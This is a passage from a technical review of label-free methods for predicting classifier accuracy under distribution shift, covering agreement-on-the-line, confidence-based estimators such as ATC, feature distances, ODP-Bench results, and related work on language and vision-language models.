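Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracy line had an R² of at least 0.95, agreement was also strongly linear, with almost the same slope and intercept, and that when R² was 0.75 or less, agreement was also weakly linear. They chose these thresholds only to sort their eight main datasets, and in their wider results the accuracy and agreement lines diverge gradually as R² falls. Scattered agreement rates are therefore a sign that the prediction may be poor.

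A clean agreement line does not guarantee a good prediction. If the new hospital defined tumours differently but had identical slides, agreement would stay the same and the procedure would predict no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy and agreement lines both fit almost perfectly, but their slopes differed significantly. The match between the lines also seems to be specific to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the networks' accuracy line, but their agreement followed a different line.

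Someone with only one network can use copies saved during its training. This gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the procedure to fine-tuned large pretrained models. Question-answering models fine-tuned from different base language models lay on a single accuracy line, and their agreement rates closely matched it. For image models, the average error in predicted accuracy was 2% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but 15% on ImageNet-C, even after excluding corruptions on which agreement was poorly correlated.

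### Confidence

A classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. If a model were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident on shifted data, so their average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) uses the change in confidence instead. Suppose a network's ID accuracy is 90%, and its average confidence is 94% on ID data and 84% on the shifted data. The simplest version of the method, difference of confidences, subtracts the ten-point fall in confidence from ID accuracy and predicts 80%. The main version first uses other shifts, for which labels exist, to estimate how much accuracy falls for each point of confidence lost. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points per point of confidence on those shifts,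 the method predicts a 15-point drop, to 75%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, predicts accuracy from the share of examples whose confidence is below a cutoff. The network above makes errors on 10% of the old data, so ATC sets the cutoff at the confidence level that 10% of the old examples fall below, say 0.6. If 23% of the new examples are below 0.6, the predicted accuracy is 77%. The method works if the share of examples below the cutoff still matches the error rate on the new data, even when confidence isn't calibrated.

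A version of ATC that uses all the class probabilities had an average error of 0.8 points on natural ImageNet shifts, 2.9 on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 2.7 on satellite images. In tests by Baek and colleagues, ATC was more accurate than ALine-D on ImageNet-V2 (1.1 points of error against 2.1) but much less accurate on the hospital slides and camera traps, where its error was about 12 points.

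Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple case with a reliable feature and a spurious one. In this case, ATC's accuracy estimate stays exact however much the spurious feature's link to the label weakens, but it is too high if the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the new data.

### Distance between features

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) represents each dataset by the mean and covariance of a network's internal features and measures the gap between datasets with the Fréchet distance. For a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 3 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. A regression then predicts accuracy from distance. If accuracy fell by 10 and 30 points on labelled test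 sets at distances of 5 and 15, it should fall by about 20 points on a new set at a distance of 10.

Guillory and colleagues fitted such regressions on artificial corruptions for 12 kinds of ImageNet model, then tested them on other corruptions and on natural shifts. On the other corruptions, the Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences both had an average error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, the error was 5.0 points for the difference of confidences and about 10 for maximum mean discrepancy, the best of the feature distances. Average confidence, which needs no regression, had an error of 9.2. A distance can therefore predict the drop in performance on shifts like those in the regression and fail on others, which fits Guan and Zhou's finding that two hospitals at similar distances had opposite changes in performance.

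The methods make different assumptions about how the loss relates to the size of the shift:

| Method | Labels needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement line | Old source | None about size, but the agreement and accuracy lines must coincide on the shift in question |
| ATC | Old source | The share of examples below the cutoff equals the error rate at every shift magnitude |
| Difference of confidences | Old source, plus shifted test sets for the regression version | Accuracy falls at a fixed rate as confidence falls |
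| Feature distance | Old source and shifted test sets | Accuracy falls at a fixed rate as distance grows, whatever the kind of shift |

### Ten methods on 29 test sets

*ODP-Bench* compares ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counts a method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7. This tests plot A, since it measures whether a method orders models correctly on one shift, so a method that underestimated every model's accuracy loss by 20 points could still score a perfect 1.

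| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA (faces), worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

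COTT compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the old data. Most methods predicted the drop well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most, but did much worse on many natural shifts.

They did worst on the last three datasets, where the training data contain a strong spurious feature and the test set holds only the group for which that feature misleads. In CelebA, for example, networks learn to link blond hair with women, and the test group is blond men. *ODP-Bench* attributes the failure to overconfidence, as the networks confidently classify these men as not blond. The failure did not occur when the benchmark tested single categories of PACS, a set of pictures in several artistic styles. Those categories had no strong spurious feature.

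The test design probably adds to the negative scores. Every man in the CelebA test group is blond, so a perfect model would always predict "blond", and its predictions would be far from the mix of labels in the old data. A poor model that labels many of the men "not blond" comes closer to the old mix, so COTT gives it a higher estimated accuracy. The group also has only 180 pictures, so a model with 50% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way, which makes the true ranking of the models uncertain.

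### Language and vision-language models

Some researchers predict whether each individual answer from a language model is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) does this using signals inside the model. In one of its five tasks, Llama 3 8B decides whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had located the internal signals that record how the price compares with each bound. The team copies such a signal from a new question into the model's processing of an old question that it answered correctly. If the output then changes as the correct algorithm requires, the model probably handled the new question correctly too.

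Counterfactual simulation was better than the model's own confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones when prices appeared in lira instead of dollars. This shift lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The AUC of confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.63, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten shifted tests. One exception was a test with longer prompts, where confidence reached 0.93 and simulation 0.86.

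The method requires knowing how the model solves the task, and researchers have worked this out only for simple tasks. A high AUC also doesn't show how large the drop is, because a score can rank answers well while its probabilities are wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) found this pattern in models trained to judge the decisions of safety filters on unfamiliar datasets.

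Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict which vision-language model will do best on new images without running any candidate on them. They ask whether an object is present in a picture, and study cues that suggest the wrong answer, such as a kitchen scene with no microwave. They edit 100 labelled images so that a cue misleads, and measure how much each model's error rises compared with a harmless edit. This rise is the model's reliance on the cue. A separate detector then estimates how often the cue misleads in the new images, and the predicted error is

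error on the old data + reliance × share of misleading questions

Suppose model A has an error of 10% on the old data and a reliance of 0.5, while model B has an error of 20% and a reliance of 0.1. At a share of 0.1, the predicted errors are 15% for A and 21% for B. At a share of 0.5, they are 35% and 25%. They are equal at a share of 0.25, so which model is better depends on the size of the shift, much as in the earlier example of animals and backgrounds.

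In preregistered tests by Mohammad and Younis, the model selected by the method had an error of 18.8% on two new image collections, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest error on the old data. The method gave no clear gain on a third collection, COCO, where most models resisted the cue. Its scores there were also several times too high when read as error rates, so it can help choose a model but does not reliably estimate the loss. The detector needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new source. Choosing by accuracy on 650 labelled examples like those in the test sets did about as well on the first two collections and better on COCO, though one calibrated detector can be used for many different mixes of questions.

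In the same study, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when pictures had pasted text with the false claim that a visible object was absent. The misled models' average confidence was still 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. Methods that chose models by confidence scored more than 40 points below the best model.

### Does the error grow with the shift?

With no shift, ATC and the difference of confidences both return the ID accuracy, so their error is zero apart from sampling noise. It is harder to establish whether the error then grows steadily. *ODP-Bench* tested one method, neighbourhood invariance, at all five severities of ImageNet-C and the smaller TinyImageNet-C. This method measures how often a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the image. Its rankings of models got worse as severity increased, but its error in points of accuracy did not necessarily grow.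 The benchmark also found that many methods worked on NICO++ and ObjectNet, although both are strong shifts.

Guillory and colleagues report errors in points. For the difference of confidences, fitted on corruptions each time, they were:

| Test data | Average loss of accuracy | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | 23 points | 5.0 points |
| Other corruptions | 33 points | 3.9 points |
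| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because a network failed on them) | 87 points | 38.9 points |

The corruptions caused a larger drop in performance than the natural shifts, but the drop was easier to predict, probably because the corruptions resembled the data used to fit the regression. On ImageNet-A, fitting the regression on natural shifts instead reduced the prediction error to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be useful.

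Garg and colleagues found that every method they tested did worse when the shifted data contained new subtypes of a class than when it contained the subtypes seen in training. ATC's error in predicting accuracy, for example, rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on a set of living things and from 10.3 to 18.3 points on a set of nonliving objects.

Huang and colleagues found that as language models' accuracy on a task fell, their confidence became notably less useful for predicting which answers were correct, while counterfactual simulation remained stable.

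A confidence-based estimate can detect even a steep drop in accuracy if the model's confidence falls too, as it does when a network's outputs drift towards the constant prediction that Kang and colleagues describe. But if a spurious feature continues to produce confident answers after it has stopped predicting the label, accuracy can keep falling while the estimate barely changes.
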